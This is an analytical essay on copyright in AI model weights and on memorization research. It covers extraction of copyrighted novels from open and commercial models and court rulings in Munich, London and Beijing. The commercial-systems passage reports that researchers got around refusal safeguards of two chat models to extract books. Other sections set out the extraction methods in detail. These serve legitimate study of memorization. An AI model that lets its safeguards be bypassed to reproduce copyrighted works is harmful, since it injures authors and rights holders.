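A photographer's choices of subject, light, angle and moment are visible in the picture, while a developer's choices show up in what the model does. If a developer trains the same model twice with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting values, the two models will usually behave much alike, but their numbers will have little in common. The developer's decisions therefore cannot explain why the file contains one set of numbers and not the other. The developer controls the model's behaviour,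 which courts have mostly left others free to imitate, but has little control over the particular sequence of numbers that a copyright in the file would have to cover.

One exception is that researchers can edit a model's weights directly to change particular behaviours, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, but such edits affect a small part of what a model does.

### Does function rule the numbers out?

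Trained weights serve only to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Henderson and Lemley call them in effect the "procedure" of an AI system, and Section 102(b) excludes procedures from copyright protection. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, treats it as settled that copyright does not protect weights, because they are internal states of a system that nobody can read as expression, and because copyright deliberately leaves functional knowledge unowned so that others can compete and build on it.

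Unreadability is a weak argument against copyright in weights, since nobody reads object code either, and copyright protects it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, an article on EU law, argues more precisely that each weight is a simple instruction that can only be expressed by stating its value, so idea and expression merge. It cites the *BSA* case on graphical interfaces, where the Court of Justice found no originality in components whose expression is "dictated by their technical function". It adds that several scholars, including Hao-Yun Chen, Peter Slowinski and Begoña Gonzalez Otero, also seem to reject copyright in models.

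This argument would also exclude object code, since a programmer can write a single-byte instruction in only one way, yet the same *BSA* judgment protects object code. Merger has to apply to the file as a whole, and it would exclude the file only if there were one or a few ways to write a file that does the same job.

An enormous number of different weight files can do the same job. Many layers of a neural network contain thousands of units that have no natural order. An engineer can swap two units in a layer, along with the numbers that belong to each, and the model will give the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, even though the file's contents have changed. Shuffling more units gives more versions than anyone could count. Retraining from a new random start produces still other weights that work about equally well.

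Merger does not exclude weights from copyright, because different weight files can perform the same function. Under the reasoning of the Federal Circuit's 2014 *Oracle* decision, a developer could cite those alternatives as evidence of expression. But Java's designers chose among their options, whereas the random starting values and the order in which the software processed the data determined which of the equivalent weight files resulted. The argument that weights are functional therefore cannot defeat protection through merger without also relying on the argument about authorship.

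One could also argue that a weight file is a method of operation no matter how many alternatives exist. The First Circuit reasoned this way about menu commands in *Lotus*, but it did not extend the reasoning to code, and Judge Sloviter had rejected a similar argument in *Franklin*. A developer could say, as Apple did in that case, that it claims only its own file and that anyone may train another model of the same design. Such a copyright would not threaten competition in the way *Shadow Derivatives* describes, since rivals could still build their own models with the same methods.

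How a judge would weigh all this is uncertain. But courts in software cases already protect a great deal of text whose only purpose is to make a machine work, so the objection that weights are purely functional looks like the weaker one when someone has copied the whole file.

### The comparison with object code

A developer suing over a copied weight file would probably begin with *Franklin*, where the copied programs were also numbers that only a machine reads. Someone who downloads a model copies every number, whereas the defendants who won the later software cases mostly wrote their own code. Henderson and Lemley accept that this is a real difference and that literal copying of object code infringes.

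Object code is a translation of source code, which people wrote, so copying it copies the programmers' work in another form, just as copying an audio file copies the song. Trained weights are not a translation of any text that a person wrote.

The weights are hard to treat as a compiled version of the developer's training program. A compiler carries over what the programmer wrote, instruction by instruction, whereas a training program describes how to adjust numbers and could be almost the same whether the data consisted of English novels or Korean recipes. The two resulting models would differ because of the data. If the weights are a translation of anything, they are a translation of the data, most of which belongs to other people.

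Developers have a better argument about the text they write themselves. A company may draft a long description of the personality it wants its model to have, pay people to write sample conversations that fit the description, and train the model on them. The description and conversations involve human creative choices, and copyright covers them as ordinary writing. The question is whether it also covers the resulting model.

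A personality such as "warm, cautious and slightly funny" is an idea, like the quarrelling fathers in the 1930 play case. US courts do protect some distinctive fictional characters independently of any one story, so a developer with a detailed invented persona might have a claim. That claim would cover only the persona, and a copier could train the persona away and keep the model's other abilities.

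Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are unprotectable "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions. One might be a very small network whose values a person set by hand to make a picture or a joke, because it would be hard to distinguish from any other work written in numbers. Commercial training doesn't produce weights this way.

### Running a weight file through the filtration test

If someone copied the Llama 3.1 70B weights file and Meta sued, a court applying the filtration test from *Altai* would probably treat the levels of the file as follows.

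| Level | What is there | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting the next token well enough to answer questions and write text | Removed as an idea |
| Architecture | The number and size of the layers and how they connect | Removed as a method, chosen mainly for performance and cost |
| Organization of the file | The names, order and number format of the blocks of weights | Removed, because inference software must be able to find and read them |
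| Values | About seventy billion numbers | In dispute |
| Notes | Any comments or description stored with the numbers | Kept, if creative enough |

People make the most deliberate decisions about the architecture. Engineers decide how many layers to use and how wide to make them, and other numbers would also have worked. But Walker's test filters out choices that efficiency dictates, and engineers make these choices to get the best performance for the money. The test also gives a reason to filter out much of the rest of the design, because it is common practice among developers of language models.

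On Duan's theory, the names of the blocks are operational because inference software looks up each block by name, and a file with the wrong names will not load unless someone changes the software. This is so even though the names might look more expressive, since somebody had to invent them. A free-text note in the same file would be communicative under the theory.

None of Walker's three filters quite fits the weight values. Efficiency does not dictate them in his sense, because countless other sets would perform as well. Outside circumstances do not dictate them either, and calling them public domain assumes that copyright does not protect them, which is the question at issue. He designed the filters to separate a programmer's creative choices from choices the task forced, so they assume that a person made the choices. A court would have to filter out the values on the more basic ground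 that no human originated them.

If the court filtered out the values, almost nothing protectable would remain. Meta would still own the copyright in any notes in the file and in the inference code and documentation its staff wrote, but a copier can delete the notes and use other software. If the court kept the values, the comparison step would be easy, because the copier took all of them.

A court might not use the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, as the First Circuit did not in *Lotus*. It could go directly to whether the weights have an author, and the outcome would be the same.

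### Owning the selection of the training data

Copyright can cover a compilation if its author selected or arranged the contents creatively, even if the author owns none of them. The Copyright Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures. It refused to protect the individual pictures but registered the book as a compilation. A developer could argue by analogy that it chose the training data creatively and that the weights embody that selection.

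Henderson and Lemley are sceptical that most training datasets qualify for copyright. Developers usually collect and filter the text automatically, and many begin with Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. They think any copyright that did exist would cover only "deliberate individualized filtering decisions".

A small dataset for fine-tuning could meet this standard more easily, for example if an editor read ten thousand conversations and kept the thousand she found wittiest. She would own a copyright in that selection and could stop others from copying the dataset.

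Copyright in the selection of a thousand training conversations would probably not stop others from copying a model trained on them. To infringe a compilation, a copier must take the creative selection or arrangement, and nobody can open a weight file and find a list of the conversations. Henderson and Lemley explain that one example may strongly affect the weights while another leaves almost no trace, and that a model can lose what it learned from earlier examples as it trains on later ones. They conclude that a model will rarely be similar enough to its dataset to count as a derivative work.

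### The EU database right

Directive 96/9, the EU's 1996 database law, offers protection that doesn't require creative authorship. Anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that weights could qualify, but this argument faces two obstacles.

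The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically and that people can access individually. In *OPAP* (C-444/02), the Court of Justice explained that one must be able to separate the items without destroying their value. The article relies on a more generous decision, *Verlag Esterbauer* (C-490/14), in which the court accepted a topographical map as a database and said that extracted material should be judged by its value to anyone interested in it, not only to a typical user. The article argues that a weight file can be a database because people clearly value model weights.

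That reasoning is wrong because a file can be valuable even if the individual items in it are not. A reader can learn where a church is from one point on a map, but learns nothing from the number 0.1 taken from the third layer of a model. The embedding table in a language model is a partial exception. It has a row of numbers for each token, and researchers sometimes look up individual rows and use them separately, so it resembles a database much more than the rest of the file does.

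The other obstacle is that the EU database right covers money spent on finding and collecting existing material, not on creating it. The Court of Justice held this in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (C-203/02), a dispute over racing data. Training costs a great deal, but that money appears to go toward creating the weights.

The article offers two replies. The first is that numbers already exist, and training only collects and organizes them. But the words and numbers in any list existed beforehand, so by this reasoning no database maker would ever create anything, and the court's distinction would disappear. The second is that weights represent information from the training data in a new form, so training structures existing data. The article cites the legal scholar Matthias Leistner, who thinks spending on the methodical structuring of raw data may count as investment in its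 presentation. This reply is more plausible, but it treats the training data as the contents of the database. Users cannot look up individual training documents in a weight file, so a developer would have trouble showing that the file meets the definition of a database.

If a court accepted the claim, the right would last fifteen years. A substantial new investment in changing the contents would start a new term, so a developer that kept retraining its model might keep renewing its protection. According to the article, the right would also cover a model that somebody else had fine-tuned, as long as a substantial part of the original remained. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so a French developer such as Mistral could qualify, while Meta's American parent company could not.

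### The British rule for works without a human author

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 seems well suited to weights. It makes the author of a computer-generated literary work the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and the Act defines a computer-generated work as one that has no human author. A developer that gathers the data, writes the training software and pays for the computers has a good claim to have made those arrangements. The fact that nobody chose the numbers, which is the main weakness of the claim under American law, would then be a condition of protection.

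The developer would still have to show that weights are a literary work, a category that includes computer programs. Patent law could offer some support. *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) concerned a patent application for a system that recommends music and other media files likely to produce a similar emotional response. British patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether a neural network is a program. The court held that it is, because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result, whatever hardware carries them out. The Court of Appeal had earlier reached the same conclusion about the weights specifically, according to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*.

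A judge in a copyright case would not have to follow a patent ruling that neural networks fall within the patent exclusion for computer programs, since the two statutes use the word "program" for different purposes. But such a ruling makes it harder to argue that a network is not a program merely because nobody wrote it in a programming language.

Originality is a more serious problem. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author can pass. The provision predates that test, judges have rarely had to apply it, and the British government has consulted on abolishing it. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on it, although the copyright claim probably faces fewer obstacles on paper in the United Kingdom than in any other major jurisdiction.

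### What the Beijing court protected

The clearest ruling on copied model parameters comes from China, where the developer won without relying on copyright. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, introduced a special effect that turned a user's face into a manga character in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on artists' hand drawings and matching images of real people. Seven weeks later Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612, launched an effect that produced very similar characters. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied its model's structure and parameters.

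Douyin won at trial, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on March 31, 2025. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that the judges found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts of an image model that detect visual patterns. The judges also considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model. Yiruike did not produce enough evidence that it had developed its own, so the court found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly.

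The court relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not the Copyright Law. It held that the model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as translated in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025), which calls this the first such ruling in China. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court put the case on a list of model decisions meant to make other courts' rulings more consistent, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

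The judges stressed how much Douyin had spent on drawings, data and computing power, and how much time and money Yiruike had saved by taking the result. These reasons would not count in an American copyright case, because *Feist* rules out investment as a basis for copyright, but they are central to a claim of unfair competition. The protection also depends on competition between the parties. The court found harm because Yiruike's effect appeared soon after Douyin's, appealed to the same users and could replace it. Someone who copied the same file for private study, or for a product that did not compete with Douyin's, would be in a much better position than Yiruike.

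## How much of the training data can be recovered from weights?

A weight file may contain text by people other than its owner, and only experiments can show how much. Researchers generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, but they could extract almost none of another novel, although Meta had trained the model on both.

### How a passage gets into the weights

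After most sentences, many continuations are plausible, so a model spreads the next token's probability over many candidates. But after "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B gives almost all the probability to the token that completes "Dursley". The same happens at each later step, and the output follows the opening line of the first Harry Potter novel. Researchers call such a distribution sharply peaked, and Lemley and Cooper compare it to a die weighted to land on three 95 percent of the time.

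English grammar does not make that opening line likely, so the peaks must come from training. Training adjusts the weights each time a passage appears in the data, which is why duplication is one known cause of memorization. Researchers cannot fully explain why a model memorizes some texts and not others.

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, so exact matches of long passages are rare. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent will reproduce a 50-token passage (about 38 words) only once in roughly 200 attempts, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

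The output also depends on the rule for choosing tokens. The software can sample at random, or it can take the most probable token at each step, which researchers call greedy decoding. It can also use beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. Greedy decoding and beam search give the same text every time on the same machine with the same settings.

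The choice of decoding rule can decide whether a test detects memorized text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted an early Llama model with 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14 percent chance of continuing with exactly the next 50 tokens, so random sampling would produce them about once in seven tries. Greedy decoding produced slightly different wording, so a test that used it and required an exact match would have missed the memorized passage.

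### Two novels from one model

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports the Harry Potter experiment. The researchers worked with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that Meta had used to train Llama. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. Once the text reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest ones, so from then on the model was continuing only its own output. The researchers' code helped by inserting the next chapter heading, because the model tended to stop at the ends of chapters.

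The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a 99.2 percent match to the Books3 text. Most differences were in formatting or British versus American spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. With the same code and only the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a prompt, the model also produced hundreds of pages of that novel almost word for word.

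The training data also included *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. The researchers tried prompts of several lengths from the start of the book, but the model wrote a different story each time. One story used the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt. The model had therefore learned something about the character, either from the novel or from other people's writing about it, but the researchers could not recover the novel's text.

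### The 50-token test

Few books can be extracted whole from a six-token prompt, so the researchers also measured memorization of shorter passages. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. The first 50 tokens in the window served as the prompt, and the researchers used the model's own probabilities to calculate how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. This avoided generating thousands of outputs. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. They tested 200 books, half picked at random, on 14 open-weight models.

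The table gives the share of each book that falls in passages at or above each of three probability levels. Pythia is a smaller model also trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
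| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At an extraction-probability threshold of 0.1 percent, the extractable share of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96 percent. With 50-token prompts, less than half of the book reaches an extraction probability of even 50 percent, which does not support Lemley and Cooper's statement that the probabilities for such books are above 95 percent in every location. The probabilities approach 100 percent only with longer prompts.

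Most models memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized the most, sometimes far more than models of similar size. About 49 percent of the popular novel *The Alchemist* was extractable from it, compared with about 4 percent from DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6 percent from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

### Could it be chance?

Sampling can in principle produce any text, so a match doesn't show that a model memorized a passage until researchers know how often it would produce that passage without having trained on it. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on books published after Meta had trained it. Excluding copyright notices and famous quotations, which also appear in many other places, the model's most likely passage from one such novel had a probability of about 10^-16, or one in ten quadrillion.

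Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, made the comparison stricter by pairing each training book with a later one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works, such as the prequel's lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model would have seen them elsewhere. The threshold for each training book was the probability of the most probable remaining passage in the later book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21.

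Across the two experiments, the chance baseline ranges from 10^-27 to 10^-16. A passage that comes out once in 1,000 attempts is therefore 10^13 (ten trillion) times more likely than the highest baseline and 10^24 times more likely than the lowest. At 1,000 outputs a second, that passage would take about a second to appear on average, while the most likely passage in the 2025 control would take more than 300,000 years.

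The baseline already accounts for the model's command of English. Choosing tokens at random from Llama 1's 32,000-token vocabulary would match a given 50-token passage about once in 10^225 attempts. The comparison therefore answers the monkeys-at-typewriters objection, which assumes that a language model chooses tokens at random.

Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of extraction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles that appeared later. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it matched 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent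 came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

A prompt can also supply the text that a model emits. Some researchers have searched for unusual prompts that make a model emit a target sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to extract a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. It worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after Meta trained the model.

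Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more broadly, comparing extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where much of the picture comes from the software that interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, because the model under test generates the text. The Harry Potter result is hard to explain unless the text came from the model, since a six-token prompt and some chapter headings cannot contain 304 pages. Haviv's point is stronger against tests that feed in half of a book to recover the other half. In those tests, the main evidence that the text comes from the model is that the same kind of prompt recovers nothing from later books.

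### Almost the same words

Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original only by a comma or a spelling. In a 2026 study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if at most five single-token changes would turn it into the original. A passage may have an enormous number of such variants, so summing all their probabilities is impractical. The researchers used a form of beam search to find the most likely variants and summed their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the true total.

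They tried four ways of counting on OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in its training data.

| How the researchers counted | Exact match | Near-verbatim match |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and data, the broadest measure gives a rate four times higher than the narrowest. Rates for later articles stayed close to zero, so coincidental matches alone do not explain the difference.

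The number of extractable sequences from *The Great Gatsby* also rose with model size, from 240 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 4,324 in the 70-billion-weight version. In the larger version, 1,606 sequences counted only because the test accepted small variations. Many of these variations were trivial, such as a space after a dash, though some may reflect different editions of the novel in the training data.

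### Commercial systems

Customers of a closed-weight model cannot inspect its probabilities, and the company usually adds safeguards against reproducing books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, from four such systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

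They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these results.

| System | Share of the book | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 percent of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The table does not rank the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result does not show whether its weights contain the rest.

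The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers could not check that each book was in it. They relied instead on the length of the matches and on a control, a novel that came out in July 2025, after the companies had collected their data. None of the four systems could continue it. The length requirement also excluded paraphrase. Given the start of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 retold the scene with the same characters in different words, and the researchers scored this as zero.

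Developers have since released newer models, which may differ in training data, size and safeguards, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to them.

### What fits in the file

In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said the company had compressed two billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into the image generator Stable Diffusion, a file of two to four gigabytes. By those figures, the images averaged about 50,000 bytes each, but even a four-gigabyte file has only two bytes per image. The model therefore cannot hold copies of more than a tiny fraction of its training images.

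A four-gigabyte model file could hold some of its training images. One percent of the file is 40 megabytes, enough for 800 images at their original size of about 50 kilobytes each, and more if training compressed them further. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 for each of its 8 billion weights, so it must have discarded nearly all the exact wording of its training text. But a single novel is very small compared with a model. The first Harry Potter book has about 80,000 words, or roughly half a megabyte of plain text. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the whole novel, even uncompressed, would occupy less than one part in 250,000 of that space.

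### Why the averages mislead

An average for a whole dataset therefore cannot show how much of a particular book a model memorized. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6 percent of the Books3 sequences that Cooper and colleagues sampled in 2025. That average could mean a page or two from every book, or the full text of 1,200 books out of 200,000 and nothing from the others. The same model memorized effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

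Earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data have the same limitation, and they came from particular models, datasets and methods. Many of the tests used greedy decoding, which misses passages that sampling would find. The 10 percent figure also appears to describe a model's capacity rather than its training data, because the source that Lemley and Cooper cite for it estimates that memorized text takes up about 10 percent of that capacity.

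Another widely quoted number is 3.6 bits memorized per weight, from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). They trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorizing them, and added data until the amount memorized stopped growing. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the results varied with model design and numerical precision.

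Other experiments have produced different estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight from training on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of when models move from memorizing to generalizing, reports about 0.78 bits per weight for its own family of models, using a similar test with random data.

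Even if 3.6 bits per weight were right for every model, it would measure only total capacity, and we could not tell from it whether a model had stored any particular novel. A model with 70 billion weights would have room for about 31 gigabytes, or some 60,000 novels the length of the first Harry Potter book, but a real model uses much of that capacity for grammar, facts and general patterns.

### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

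Extracting a text from a model shows that the text was in the weights, if the result is properly checked against chance, but a failed attempt may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompt. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Exact matching, greedy decoding and a system's refusals can also hide memorized text, and further training sometimes brings out passages that ordinary prompting missed.

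Some memorized text is also too improbable to extract by sampling in practice. Using the matched comparison, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, the share of the book in passages more probable than anything in the author's later novel. Only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the highest of their thresholds, 10^-21, extracting a passage by sampling would take about seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. They therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it beats the baseline and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

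They also warn that a passage below the threshold is not evidence against memorization. That caution is sensible for a single passage and a single kind of prompt, but it seems too strong for a whole book. The method detected memorization across most of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but only one passage of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, beat the baseline. It is reasonable to conclude that the model retained much less of *Killer Instinct*, and of *Sandman Slim*, for which the 50-token test and the longer prompts repeatedly failed. A better method could still find more of either book, as newer methods have already done for other books.

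## When does a court treat a model as a copy of its training data?

A text that scientists consider memorized may still fall outside a statute's definition of a copy, so extraction experiments alone cannot settle whether a court will treat a model as a copy of its training data. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite results, and in July 2026 the Munich court extended its ruling on song lyrics to music.

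### The Munich rulings

GEMA sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced large parts of these lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that its models store only patterns learned from the whole training set, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

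The Munich court ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and found the songs too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence. It therefore considered the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models. The judges did not decide how memorization works or whether "storing" is the right word for it, because it was enough for them that the text would come out again. The EU directive behind the German rule gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and under the Court of Justice's case law a reproduction counts even if people need a technical aid to perceive it. It also did not matter that a model represents text as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the memorized lyrics were often close to 100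 percent.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that developers may extract information such as grammar rules and common word choices and turn it into weights. But it held that memorizing whole lyrics went beyond analysis, because the text stays in the model and serves no further mining purpose. The judges distinguished the case from a 2024 Hamburg decision about LAION, a group that had copied images to build a training dataset.

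According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the judgment confirms that the exception covers training, provided the model does not memorize its training data. That condition is hard to meet, since Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate all memorization.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the ruling on technical grounds. It separates model development into five stages and places the ordinary copies at the start, when developers collect and convert the texts. During training, the software makes mostly brief copies in memory and overwrites them. This describes training fairly, but the court based its finding on what users could get out of the finished model. The post also objects that GEMA obtained the lyrics through highly specific prompting. That would undermine the evidence if the prompts supplied the words of the song, but the court found that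 simple requests were enough.

GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs, needed a different kind of test because the alleged copying was in the music. Suno did not dispute that it had trained two versions of its model on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026), GEMA gave the model each song's lyrics, its title and a style instruction, without specifying melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It entered each song's prompt unchanged between 4 and 176 times and generated outputs in which listeners could recognize protected musical elements of the originals.

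Suno argued that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the resemblance. On July 31, 2026, the court rejected this, reasoning that the prompts contained no musical instructions and that repeating a prompt does not steer the result. As in the OpenAI case, it inferred memorization from matches too long and complex to be random.

The music test is weaker evidence than the lyrics test. Lyrics suggest a rhythm because their syllables have to fit the tune, so the prompts may have supplied a little of the music. The number of attempts also matters, because a melody that appeared in most of 176 outputs would be much better evidence than one that appeared once. GEMA could have strengthened its case with the control that researchers use for books, by prompting the model with the lyrics of songs released after training and checking whether their real melodies appeared. The court's inference is reasonable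 for a long and distinctive melody but less so for a short phrase in a common style. Morrison Foerster expects the finding about repeated prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

According to Conventus Law, Suno's model does not contain the recordings because the company's software rounds the musical data to a limited set of levels before training, which discards fine detail. GEMA's claim did not depend on the recordings, because a composition survives the loss of that detail. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard information.

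The court again refused to apply the data-mining exception. It held that the exception covers extracting songs and converting them into machine-readable form, but not memorizing them, which is an end result rather than a step toward analysis. Suno also lacked the lawful access that the exception requires, because it had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing a technical lock on downloads. Suno argued that it had met its copyright obligations by publishing a summary of its training data, as the EU's AI Act requires. The court replied that the AI Act creates no new exception.

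Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the court found a reproduction there. It also found that the training in the United States, the outputs, and offering the model to the public each infringed. That last finding would make a developer liable for offering a model that has memorized songs, even if no customer ever asked for one of them.

The OpenAI judgment is under appeal, and the Suno judgment was not final as of August 2026. The EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the question for all member states, but its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, will probably not do so. In that case, a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. On November 3, the Court's adviser on the case recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. His reasons,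 given in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), are that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on those articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all the publisher's right covers.

Szpunar nevertheless gave views on training, some of them provisional. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he thinks the data-mining exception usually applies, as long as the developer avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. This is compatible with the Munich rulings, which also allow training that leaves no copy behind. The Court often follows opinions like Szpunar's but does not have to.

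### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London after Stable Diffusion began producing pictures that carried Getty's watermark, sometimes blurred. Stability acknowledged that LAION-5B, the dataset it had used to train the model, contained watermarked Getty images.

Getty's copyright case was much narrower by the end of the trial, as Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) explains. Getty dropped its claim over copying during training because Stability had trained the model in the United States, and its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. That left secondary infringement, which in British law covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was itself an infringing copy and had been imported by download.

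On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" that people import, but held that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. The weights had never held Getty's pictures, whereas a memory chip in an earlier case about Sony's PlayStation had been an infringing copy, though only while it held the data.

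The judge relied on expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns and is far too small to store all of its training images. She accepted that memorization can still occur, for example with watermarks that recur across many images, but found no evidence that the model had memorized any of the copyright works in the case.

Getty obtained permission to appeal on a different point. Under section 27(3) of the British copyright statute, an article is "also" an infringing copy if someone imports it and making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed. Getty argues that making a model includes training it, and that training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed because it required copying the photographs. Carpmaels & Ransford, a law firm, thinks the judge probably got this wrong. It compares a model to a cake, since mixing the ingredients is part of making a cake even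 if nobody can recover them afterwards.

The word "also" supports Getty, since it suggests a second definition that need not repeat the first. The cake analogy helps Getty less, because a cake made with stolen eggs is not a copy of an egg, and the subsection still defines an infringing copy. Smith had answered that it was not enough that the photographs were copied while the model was being made.

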